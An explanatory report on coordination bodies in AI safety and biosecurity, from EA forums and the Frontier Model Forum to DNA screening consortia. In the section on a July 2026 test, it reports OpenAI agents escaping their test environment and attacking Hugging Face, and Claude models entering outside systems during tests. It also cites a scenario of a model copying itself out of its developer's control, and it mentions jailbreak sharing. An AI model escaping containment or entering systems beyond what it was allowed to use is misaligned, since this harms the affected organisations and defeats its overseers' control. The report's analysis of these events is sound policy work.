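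Organisers of national and local groups complained that the forum had left them out. A co-director of the Dutch national EA organisation asked why a meeting about community-building included so few people who did that work directly. Another organiser sorted the 31 published names by type of work and found grant-makers, event organisers and career advisers, but nobody running a regional group. Several attendees had done such work before, but the organiser thought this experience went out of date within three to six months, especially after the collapse of FTX. The organiser also thought that regional groups heard about members' worries before anyone else.

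Commenters also complained about the make-up of the list. One could identify only two attendees with experience building communities in non-English-speaking countries, where about 40% of respondents to EA's 2022 community survey lived. Another saw only one person who worked mainly on animal welfare. Twelve attendees had kept their names off the list, and one commenter thought it wrong for anyone to influence such decisions anonymously. Another replied that people might have strong personal reasons for privacy.

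The critics also suggested that the regional groups elect one or two delegates, or that the organisers pick some ordinary members at random. They further proposed a separate, continuing discussion between leaders and members to help set the forum's agenda. One organiser accepted that they might have got the balance wrong and offered to circulate a regional organiser's views to the attendees.

How much the omission mattered depends on how much influence the forum had. If attendees only exchanged news and then made their own plans, local organisers mainly missed a chance to be heard. But CEA also said the discussions might shape EA's future and entrench the attendees' roles. People who run national groups depend on some of those attendees for money and services, so they had good reason to want to attend, even though the forum took no votes.

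### An attempt to coordinate American advocates

Jason Green-Lowe tried to coordinate groups that were asking politicians for different things. He was executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small organisation that lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws. Green-Lowe explained in *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)* that CAIP wanted these laws to make companies less likely to build or release extremely dangerous models.

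Green-Lowe discussed coordination in an exchange under the fifth post in the same series, which *An Activist View of AI Governance* summarises. A reader who worked at CeSIA, the French AI safety centre, complained that the movement was highly uncoordinated, with everyone pushing their own idea. Green-Lowe replied that he had put some work into coordinating American AI safety advocates and had found it "somewhat helpful". He thought the organisations' different funders, principles and interests limited what coordination could achieve, and that telling them what the others were doing would not make them all switch to one task.

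He didn't say how many groups took part or what any of them did differently, so this is one organiser's impression. It still deserves some weight, because organisers have little reason to play down their own results and Green-Lowe's post gives many examples of the problem.

The post lists eleven "orphaned" policies, which researchers had proposed but nobody was taking to the people who could adopt them. Green-Lowe blamed a shortage of advocates, estimating that AI governance had at least three researchers for each one. In 2020, for instance, researchers proposed that AI companies promise to share out most of any enormous future profits. They included a scale of possible rates, but by Green-Lowe's account nobody had written the clause a company would need to add to its charter. His own organisation had favoured compulsory insurance for AI developers but never settled how much cover they should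 have to buy.

Another of the eleven shows why publishing a list of gaps may not fill them. American competition law discourages rival companies from agreeing on how they do business. In 2021 a legal research group suggested that the government promise not to prosecute AI developers for meeting to discuss minimum safety standards. According to Green-Lowe, nobody had since drafted the letter that the responsible official would have to sign, although it might be only a few pages long.

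Suppose ten organisations read this and agree that somebody should write the letter. The first has a grant to produce research papers, and its funder may be wary of anything that looks like lobbying. A second wants to halt the development of advanced AI and may see little point in helping companies agree on minimum standards for continuing it. A third could write the letter well, but it would spend weeks on a draft, and another group with better contacts at the Justice Department might get the credit. All ten know about the gap, but each has a reason to leave it to the others.

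If one group does write the letter, the other nine have to decide whether to support it. Green-Lowe estimated that the average congressional staff member can spend only 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI, so ten groups with ten proposals would get at most about three minutes each. They might achieve more by using all the time on one proposal, but nine of them would have to give up their own and explain to their donors why they had spent the year promoting another group's.

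Disagreements over principle can be harder to settle than disagreements over credit. Green-Lowe found that when his team at CAIP raised a ban or pause on superintelligence, congressional staff tended to give them blank stares and end the meeting. Even if CAIP and PauseAI had known each other's plans well, CAIP could not have joined PauseAI in asking for a pause without losing some of its access to congressional staff.

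Information did help one reader of the post, who asked whether transparency rules for AI companies were orphaned too. Green-Lowe named three bills already before Congress and said only a little useful drafting remained. Anyone thinking of writing a transparency bill from scratch could now choose something else without giving anything up. Like the newcomer from Brussels, this reader asked before having staff, a grant or a reputation tied to one answer, which is when news of other people's work is most likely to change what someone does.

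CAIP closed in 2025. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, by a former employee, gives lack of money as the immediate cause. But people familiar with the funders persuaded the writer that CAIP's own mistakes had mattered more than the writer first thought. CAIP had hired too quickly, which left some staff in the wrong jobs and the team without certain technical skills. The team also disagreed about how to pursue its mission, and two founding members left early. The writer still thought that funders set too high a bar for advocacy, partly because they feared that clumsy lobbying would make AI safety a partisan issue.

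The writer cited more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years and three draft bills that offices had changed at CAIP's suggestion, but admitted that they didn't really know what difference the work had made. As far as the writer knew, no other advocacy group was still developing detailed legislation that could substantially reduce the risk from AI.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) continued some of its coordinating work after losing most of its staff. It said a small reserve would allow it to keep reviewing legislation in confidence and supporting its Policy Advocacy Network. Through such grassroots work, CAIP had brought student groups and other volunteers to Washington, on the theory that twenty groups together are harder to dismiss than one. To resume full operations, it would have needed about $150,000 a month for at least six months. The total of at least $900,000 is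 about nine times AISafety.com's present annual budget.

### Which functions lasted?

| Function | Provider | What it relied on | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directory and map | AISafety.com | One main grant and many volunteers | Running, with two paid staff |
| Fiscal sponsorship, coaching and links | AI Safety Support | Three funders, one of which collapsed | Closed in July 2023 |
| Career calls | Arkose | Grants | Closed in 2025 |
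| Calls and courses for European organisers | ENAIS | A small team and local organisers | Active in winter 2026 |
| Grants and training for student groups | Kairos | A funder's decision to hand over its own programme | Grew |
| Assigning owners to projects | Meta Coordination Forum | CEA's events staff | Met again in 2024; never published the 2023 list |
| Joint work by US advocates | Green-Lowe at CAIP | One director and his organisation's grants | CAIP laid off most staff in 2025 |

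Cheap services survived better than expensive ones. Volunteers can keep a directory going through a bad year, and a monthly call needs little more than an organiser and a link. Coaching and lobbying depend on particular people working full-time, so they end almost as soon as the salaries stop. Kairos is the exception. It has paid staff and has grown, but it also took over work that the field's largest funder wanted to hand over.

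Seven cases are too few to show that the survivors lasted because they cost little. They may also have been better run, or have suited their funders better. Survival is also weak evidence of usefulness. A directory that nobody uses can stay online for years, and Arkose closed despite having better evidence of its usefulness than most of the survivors have published.

The bodies also had fewer independent funders than their number suggests. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported AISafety.com, AI Safety Support and CAIP. Its willingness to back small and unusual projects kept several of them going, but a change in its priorities could affect seemingly unrelated services. Two of the three have closed anyway, so its support was not enough without other large donors.

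Dependence on one person is harder to see from outside. AISafety.com needed Elverlin's money before it had a grant, and the effort to coordinate American advocates is known mainly through the man who led it. The forum had a whole organisation behind it, but its public project list did not go ahead because only a few events staff had the job of contacting project owners, and they were busy.

The evidence that any of these bodies prevented wasteful duplication consists of a few incidents. AISafety.com's builders reused existing lists, Open Philanthropy closed a programme that Kairos could run instead, and Green-Lowe told a reader that transparency bills already existed. None of them estimated how much time or money this saved. AISafety.com could start to measure this by asking users of its map whether they dropped or changed a project because of what they found, and asking again a few months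 later whether they had stuck to that decision.

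## What have company and government networks on AI risk achieved?

Community coordinators don't have access to an AI company's internal findings. If the company's staff find that their model will help people attack a hospital's computers, they may tell other companies, a government or the public, but coordinators will hear about it only if the staff tell the public. Three larger bodies, the Partnership on AI, the Frontier Model Forum and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, have tried to connect companies and governments directly.

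### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in 2016 and promised non-corporate members as many board seats as companies. Its founding director wrote in the *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020) that the partnership was based on the premise that making AI safe, fair and inclusive was a shared responsibility. By late 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profits. Companies and foundations funded it, and it could recommend good practice but could not require it.

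The Partnership has mostly produced research and guidance. It also launched the AI Incident Database in 2020, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Much of the database comes from press reports, so companies can use it to learn from each other's public failures but not to find out about failures that were kept secret.

Access Now, which defends people's rights online, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020 after about a year as a member. In its letter to the Partnership's leaders, it said it had learned from the other members but saw an ever smaller role for civil society and had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes. It also left because it wanted governments to ban facial recognition and had concluded that the Partnership was unlikely to support a ban, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from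 Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020).

One resignation is limited evidence about a body as large as the Partnership on AI, and an outside group can easily miss changes inside a company. The best rebuttal would be an example of a product that a member changed or withdrew because of the Partnership. In the 2020 annual report, the Partnership's acting executive director praised its successes in building consensus, but members can agree without changing any products. Equal board seats also couldn't resolve the dispute over facial recognition. Some member companies sold the technology, so a body that needed their agreement was unlikely to call for a ban.

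### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum avoids such disputes by admitting only companies that develop advanced AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Meserole (2026), its executive director, described it to a US congressional subcommittee in June 2026 as an industry-supported non-profit with these six members. Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developers are not members. The Forum can't stop a member from releasing a model.

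The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund pays independent researchers to study how to test advanced models. The forum's founding companies and several philanthropists announced the fund in 2023 with more than $10 million, less than a tenth of what the British government put into its AI Security Institute.

The Forum also publishes short technical reports. Two from early 2025 covered thresholds, the points at which a company's policy requires stronger safeguards, and how to report tests of a model's ability to assist biological work. Common terms make it easier to compare companies' policies, though each company still sets its own thresholds.

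In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to advanced AI. It had taken about a year for their experts and lawyers to define what it would cover, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | A prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards (a jailbreak) |
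| Threats | Signs that a particular group is trying to break into a company's models |
| Capabilities of concern | Evidence that a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or act on its own |

If Google's testers find a new jailbreak, they can send it to the other five companies, whose staff try it on their own models and fix any that are vulnerable. Google reveals a weakness to its competitors but can expect warnings from them in return.

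The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes. The update gave no figures and didn't describe any case in which a warning changed a company's plans. There are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret, but the Forum could, without helping attackers, publish how many warnings members sent and how quickly others acted on them.

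The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) called the agreement narrowly scoped. The Forum's own *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguishes sharing information from reporting an incident to an authority within a set time, and from responding to an incident as it happens together with the people affected. The 2025 agreement deals with sharing, so a company could follow it fully and still have no joint plan for an emergency.

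Members probably share information most readily when they benefit directly. According to the blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to exchange methods for detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models. The blog is a weak source, but the story is plausible because each company loses money if a competitor copies its model cheaply.

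### What competitors may tell each other

Competition law bars rivals from agreeing to raise prices, hold back products or divide up customers, but not from warning each other about hackers. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal article on Mondaq, describes that statement as a useful model for AI companies. The statement covers technical information such as the signature of an attack, not prices, costs, output or strategic plans, and it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

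The limit matters most when a member finds a serious danger. If OpenAI tells the other members that its newest model can carry out a dangerous attack, each of them can check its own models. But if they then agree to delay their next releases by three months, a court may treat the agreement as competitors restricting supply. The lawyers advise companies to define any joint project narrowly and keep making their own decisions. Each company would therefore have to decide whether to delay without any assurance that the others would do the same, even if all six would prefer to wait.

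### The International Network of AI Safety Institutes

Several governments have set up teams to test AI models. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States formed a network of these teams. The members do most of the work with their own staff and budgets. The network can't force a company to hand over a model or a government to act on a test result.

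It has run three joint testing exercises. In the first, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean specialists tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, use of several languages, and whether it invented details missing from a text it was given. This was a pilot to find out whether institutes in different countries could run the same test.

Singapore led the second exercise in early 2025, when nine members tested two models that anyone can download. They wrote prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and translated more than 6,000 of them. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm. The reliability of the marking varied too, since an AI judge and a human reviewer didn't always agree on whether an answer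 was safe. Few institutes could have found this out alone, because few employ speakers of all ten languages.

The third exercise, later in 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity. The participants focused more on what makes such tests hard to run than on the models' scores, so the results provide little evidence about which agents are dangerous.

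The joint tests were run in addition to national ones, and no member has announced that it dropped a test because another had already run it. The joint exercises relied largely on public material, while the British and American institutes continued to examine unreleased models under their own arrangements with companies. The closest example of a shared national test was in late 2024, when those two institutes examined a new version of Anthropic's Claude before its release, though each also ran some tests of its own. Some of that overlap may have been useful checking, but the network hasn't published an estimate of how much work it has saved its members.

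In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) describes the change as part of a wider trend; the British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The UK became the network's coordinator, or what Provan and Kenis call a lead organisation.

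The British minister Kanishka Narayan said the new role would make trust "the foundation of progress". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the coordinator's job as helping to shape rigorous ways of measuring AI, and does not mention passing on urgent warnings.

The renaming followed a meeting in San Diego, where members and company researchers discussed how to automate tests. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, reported a preliminary consensus that matched much of its own staff's existing work, including a draft guide to automated testing. Other members may save time by adopting that draft instead of writing their own, but the member with the most finished work would then set the common practice.

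### A test in summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents got out of the test environment and hundreds took part in the attack, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI's staff didn't notice for several days (Perrigo 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). News of this and of similar incidents at Anthropic spread as follows.

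| Date | What people learned | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An AI agent had entered Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face announced it |
| 21 July | The agent came from OpenAI's tests | OpenAI investigated, then published a blog post |
| 30 July | Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests | Anthropic reviewed its past tests, then published a blog post |

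There is no public record of the Partnership, the Forum or the network of institutes passing on any of these warnings. The Forum's exchanges are confidential, so its members may have alerted one another privately. MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident* reported that Anthropic began its review after learning of OpenAI's incident, but not how it had learned. OpenAI's blog post had been public for nine days when Anthropic published its findings, so Anthropic could have learned of the incident without a private channel.

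A better channel could not have helped before anyone had noticed a problem. OpenAI didn't know that its agents had left the test, and Anthropic found its own three cases only when it went back to look. Publicity seems to have worked, since OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to check its records, and Anthropic then encouraged other developers to do the same. A confidential notice to Forum members might have had the same effect, but it wouldn't have reached developers outside the Forum.

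A channel might have been more useful in the five days between the first two announcements. With one, Hugging Face could have sent technical traces of the intruder to the security team of every large developer, and OpenAI might have recognised its own agents sooner. But Hugging Face didn't belong to the Forum. In February the Forum had planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other companies that build the most advanced models. That starting group would still have excluded Hugging Face, which mainly hosts other people's models.

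Hugging Face also had trouble getting help. It tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the request, so it used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited* reported that this caused debate among security specialists. A standing arrangement could have given Hugging Face a number to call, and a developer could have confirmed who was calling and switched off the refusals. This modest service would have required no agreement about AI policy.

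The companies responded to the attack partly by founding another body. Nvidia and 36 other companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to share open models, data and tools for defence. Microsoft belongs to both the alliance and the Forum, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were not among the alliance's members when it was announced. The alliance may well produce useful tools, but a company with news of a similar attack now has one more group to consider telling, and the developer whose agents caused this attack was not a member.

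### The "coordination gap"

Four months before the attack, Mengesha (2026) argued in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies plan carefully to prevent disasters but not to respond to them together. The preprint was presented at the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Mengesha notes that companies' safety policies contain clear internal triggers, such as a test result that stops a release, but don't explain what a cloud provider, a power company or a government should expect once a trigger goes off. These organisations would have their first serious conversation about it during an emergency.

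Mengesha's explanation is that preparation benefits all of society, while the burden falls on whoever prepares. Suppose a response team costs one company $10 million a year and prevents expected losses of $4 million at each of the Forum's six members and $40 million among the public. The team is worth $64 million to everyone together but only $4 million to the company paying for it, so the company doesn't hire it. If the six shared the cost, each would pay about $1.7 million and avoid $4 million in losses, but each would gain even more if the other five paid.

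Companies also have reasons to avoid commitments. A published plan limits what managers can do later and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators. A threshold set too low causes false alarms, which make people take the next alarm less seriously, while one set too high misses real harm. Someone also has to keep paying for monitoring in years when nothing happens. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups could avoid a simulated climate disaster if their members contributed enough money. Cooperation collapsed when players didn't know how much was enough, because each then doubted that the others would contribute.

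Mengesha proposes a registry of plans, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as one in which a model copies itself out of a company's control but can't make itself more capable. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what they would spend. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicting plans. Organisations with good plans might get easier access to government contracts, and a company that failed to follow its plan could forfeit a bond. A first version would need only some scenarios, organisations willing to file plans, a reviewer and regular exercises.

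Other fields have similar arrangements. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear regulators use a common scale to describe how serious an accident is. Mengesha accepts that AI is harder, because its harms don't fall into such clear categories and its institutions haven't had decades to build trust. Mengesha also warns that companies might file impressive plans they can't carry out or influence the choice of scenarios, and that the registry might make everyone feel safer than they are.

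The argument is persuasive about incentives, but the preprint has no data on what companies spend on preparing to respond, and nobody has tried the registry. The Hugging Face attack only partly supports the argument. With a registered plan, Hugging Face might have known whom to call, but OpenAI's staff wouldn't have learned from it that their agents had escaped. The Forum's agreement also shows that companies will pay for some coordination when they benefit from it. The gap is likely to be widest for preparations that mainly protect outsiders such as Hugging Face. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), published in November, likewise called for incident information to reach everyone able to respond, and for responsibilities to be assigned according to who controls the models and systems involved.

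### The calls to slow down

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than the employees' open letter of July, arguing in an essay that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could catch up. He proposed independent evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, common safety standards in the industry, and international coordination on the rate of progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the essay, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Altman also promised to admit such evaluators.

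By 20 September, these endorsements had led four consumers to sue Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that the plaintiffs had built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei himself had written that coordination on pace would need a government waiver. Whatever the court decides, the case gives company lawyers a reason to advise executives to say less about one another's plans.

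AI companies then asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from competition law, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, who used that phrase, suspected that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the largest companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate coordination on safety and offered a meeting to any developer with a concern. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argued that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance, which might serve part of the purpose of the unwritten letter on Green-Lowe's list of orphaned policies.

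OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was planning a body with Anthropic and Google, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The three hoped to launch it by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. It would be modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the business, whereas nobody has said how the new authority would enforce its standards. A government agency also supervises FINRA. The companies had wanted federal oversight too, until a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the administration. By early December there was no confirmed report of a launch.

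The new body could also duplicate existing ones. The US government's AI testing centre already examines some models, and the planners hadn't decided whether the new body would also run tests or how the two would divide the work. Some planners doubted that the centre had the resources to do enough testing. This account comes from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which already works on industry practice. A person who had been involved in the Forum's work told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry about a risk by setting up a new organisation, and that this may not solve the problem.

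The US government brought more companies together on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to oversee the controls, an outside assessment and a board committee to receive the results. The accord also says the signatories "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* said this line might be the most important in the document if it worked as the waiver Amodei wanted. But a voluntary accord doesn't change competition law, and private plaintiffs can still sue.

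Product launches continued. Anthropic released one model in late September and another on 7 October, and OpenAI released new versions of its models in November. The clearest slowdown on record came when OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, and it needed no one else's agreement to do that. A joint slowdown would also need a common measure of speed. In November OpenAI published figures on how much better its models had become at predicting text during their initial training. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, it asked other companies to publish theirs and proposed using the measure to set the pace.

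The Accord has moved faster than the other plans. On 3 December officials met its signatories and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will stop its models from entering systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold their first board reviews by then. None of the dates concerns how fast the companies develop their models.

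## What have biosecurity's coordinating bodies achieved?

Companies that make DNA to order agreed on a common safety standard in 2009, so they have had much longer than AI companies to learn how well companies keep voluntary promises. Their consortium has achieved more than any other coordinating body in biosecurity, but in 2026 its chair signed a letter asking for a law.

### Why DNA companies had to coordinate

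A researcher can send a DNA sequence to a synthesis company and receive the physical molecule within days. In 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat. The incident drew attention to screening, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a paper from EBRC, an American engineering biology consortium.

Screening software compares each DNA order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, writing as head of the DNA company Ansa Biotechnologies, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue. Companies that screen may lose orders to competitors that don't.

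The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) called the cost of screening modest but agreed that the market favours companies that avoid it, including some in the United States and many elsewhere. NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit) pointed out that screening also takes a larger share of the price as DNA gets cheaper, because much of its cost is fixed. If screening costs an average of $5 an order, it takes 5% of the price of a $100 gene, but 20% if competition pushes the price down to $25.

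Customers with bad intentions can also shop around. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* observes that a single lax supplier can defeat the system for everyone. Careful companies therefore had good reason to want their competitors to screen too.

### The consortium and its 80%

Five companies announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium on 19 November 2009, according to *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (European Biotechnology Science and Industry News, 2009). They were Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0 (now ATUM), GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT). They had been consulting the FBI, two other US departments and European governments for more than three years. Their press release, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (ATUM), set out what each member would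 do.

Members compare every gene order, and the proteins it could produce, with a shared database of regulated pathogens. They also check it against at least one public sequence library. They verify each customer's identity, take special care over genes from the most tightly controlled organisms and keep records for at least eight years. They reserve the right to refuse an order and to notify the authorities, but do not promise to do either. In a 2017 revision, members went further on one point and agreed not to make any sequence whose best match is the smallpox virus.

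The shared database probably saves the most work. Governments list dangerous organisms and toxins but don't generally say which DNA sequences are a concern, so without the consortium each company would have to work this out for itself. Nobody seems to have estimated how many hours the database saves. In 2025 the consortium created a separate body, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, to build an agreed list with a wider group of experts.

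The consortium's market share is much less certain. The five founders said in 2009 that they had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The consortium claimed the same share in a 2018 press release (SynBioBeta, 2018), and by 2022 it had 23 members. New members may have joined just fast enough to keep up with a growing market, or people may have kept repeating the old figure. EBRC attributed the 80% to the consortium and noted that nobody knew what share of orders companies screen. More recently, *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, credited members with only "the majority" of capacity.

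NTI's estimate that about one in five orders goes unscreened seems to come from subtracting the consortium's share of capacity from 100%. That works only if members screen all their orders, other companies screen none, and the consortium's share of capacity equals its share of orders. Some companies outside the consortium do screen, and some members may screen badly.

A world map of DNA suppliers lists more than 700 companies, of which over 500 need to screen orders, according to a copy of the map's page on Longterm Wiki. Most of the companies on the map must be outside the consortium, and not every consortium member makes DNA, since one sells screening software. About 34% of the world's providers are in China, by ChinaTalk's count, and the consortium has some Chinese members. The largest suppliers may still handle most orders, but the hundreds of small ones matter more to someone looking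 for a supplier that won't screen.

Before joining, companies must show that they can screen orders, but EBRC reported that the consortium didn't test them again. A member could let its database go out of date or cut its screening staff without failing any test. Members also have no legal duty to report a suspicious order. US guidance suggests telling the FBI, but NSCEB's *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024), by staff of a US commission on biotechnology, found no law that required a provider to act. A customer turned away by one company could try another.

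Gammack, whose company screens its orders, called the arrangement useful but "largely an honor system". The number of refused orders would be a better measure of its success than market share, though some of those orders would come from honest researchers with poor paperwork. The 2009 protocol required members to keep screening records but did not require them to publish these.

### A free tool for companies outside

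The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) tries to make screening easier for others, and it compiles the supplier map. It grew out of NTI's biology programme and launched in February 2024 as an independent Swiss foundation, according to Longterm Wiki's *IBBIS (International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science)*.

Its main product is the Common Mechanism, free screening software that NTI began developing with the World Economic Forum. Companies run it on their own computers, so they don't have to show customers' designs to anyone else. *Developing a common global baseline for nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Wheeler, 2024) presents it as a basic capability that could help more countries adopt screening. A small supplier no longer has to buy or write the software, but it still has to pay someone to investigate the matches, so the tool removes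 only part of careless competitors' cost advantage.

There is very little evidence of who uses IBBIS's screening software. *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape* (Peresson 2025), a set of IBBIS slides, names one user, CATALOG, which stores data in DNA. CATALOG builds its products from a fixed library of short pieces, which it can screen once and then combine freely. Most of the companies that matter here receive new designs from strangers every day, and CATALOG's unusual case is little evidence of whether they have adopted the tool. IBBIS may not know how many have, because the software is free and runs locally.

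IBBIS also works on standards, including ISO 20688-2, an international standard for gene synthesis. In November 2025 it launched a consortium on screening standards, partly to avoid differing national rules with gaps between them, according to Longterm Wiki. The aim is sensible, but a company that wants to help write the rules now has to follow two new consortia as well as the original one and its own government.

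The tool is free, so IBBIS needs donors. One of its programmes has more secure funding than most bodies that serve AI safety, because Microsoft gave it an endowment. The endowment resulted from an emergency repair, and Microsoft didn't announce the amount.

### Repairing the software in secret

In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and a colleague, Bruce Wittmann, found that AI protein-design tools had exposed a weakness in DNA companies' screening software. They reported the weakness to the chief executives and chief scientists of two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and IDT, which helped them test it.

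The researchers followed a practice from cybersecurity, where people who find a flaw keep it secret until others can install a fix. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how they decided whom to tell. Jake Beal, who works for the screening-software maker RTX BBN, argued that there was no point in excluding anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because they were already close to the problem.

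The final team had 12 people from eight organisations, including Microsoft, the two DNA suppliers, IBBIS, the University of Birmingham and makers of competing screening software. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they worked in confidence for ten months to develop and distribute the repairs, and delayed publication until companies had widely adopted them. Their paper appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, about two years after the project began.

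Government agencies and biosecurity organisations disagreed over how much the team should reveal in the paper. Some wanted enough detail for others to reproduce the work, while others wanted the team to reveal less. *Science* rejected the first version because it was too vague to reproduce, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

The solution was to have IBBIS hold the sensitive data and software. Researchers who want them must state their identity, employer and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The material is divided into tiers by how dangerous it could be, and approved users sign agreements that include a promise to keep it secret. IBBIS can release material once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft's endowment pays for this. According to Horvitz, no leading journal had formally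 endorsed such a system before.

This is the best-documented success of coordination in either field, though most of the account comes from the people who did the work. Microsoft says companies around the world have adopted the repairs but doesn't say how many. The repairs also don't help at companies that never screened.

IBBIS had not yet launched when Horvitz found the problem, so the first phone calls seem to have depended on his own contacts and Microsoft's reputation. A junior researcher at a small university might have struggled to reach the same chief executives. IBBIS became useful later, as a custodian of the data that didn't compete with the companies or need to publish the data itself. Hugging Face could have benefited from a similar body during the attack of July 2026.

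### Four people and a treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. Its members created an Implementation Support Unit in Geneva in 2006 with three staff, and in 2022 agreed to add a fourth. The equivalent organisation for chemical weapons employs several hundred people.

The unit's staff prepare meetings, help governments with national laws and match offers of assistance with requests. They also collect the declarations that member states promise to submit each year on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks. In many years only about half the members have submitted one. The unit can remind the others and circulate the declarations it receives, but it has no mandate to judge whether they are true or to investigate a suspicious laboratory.

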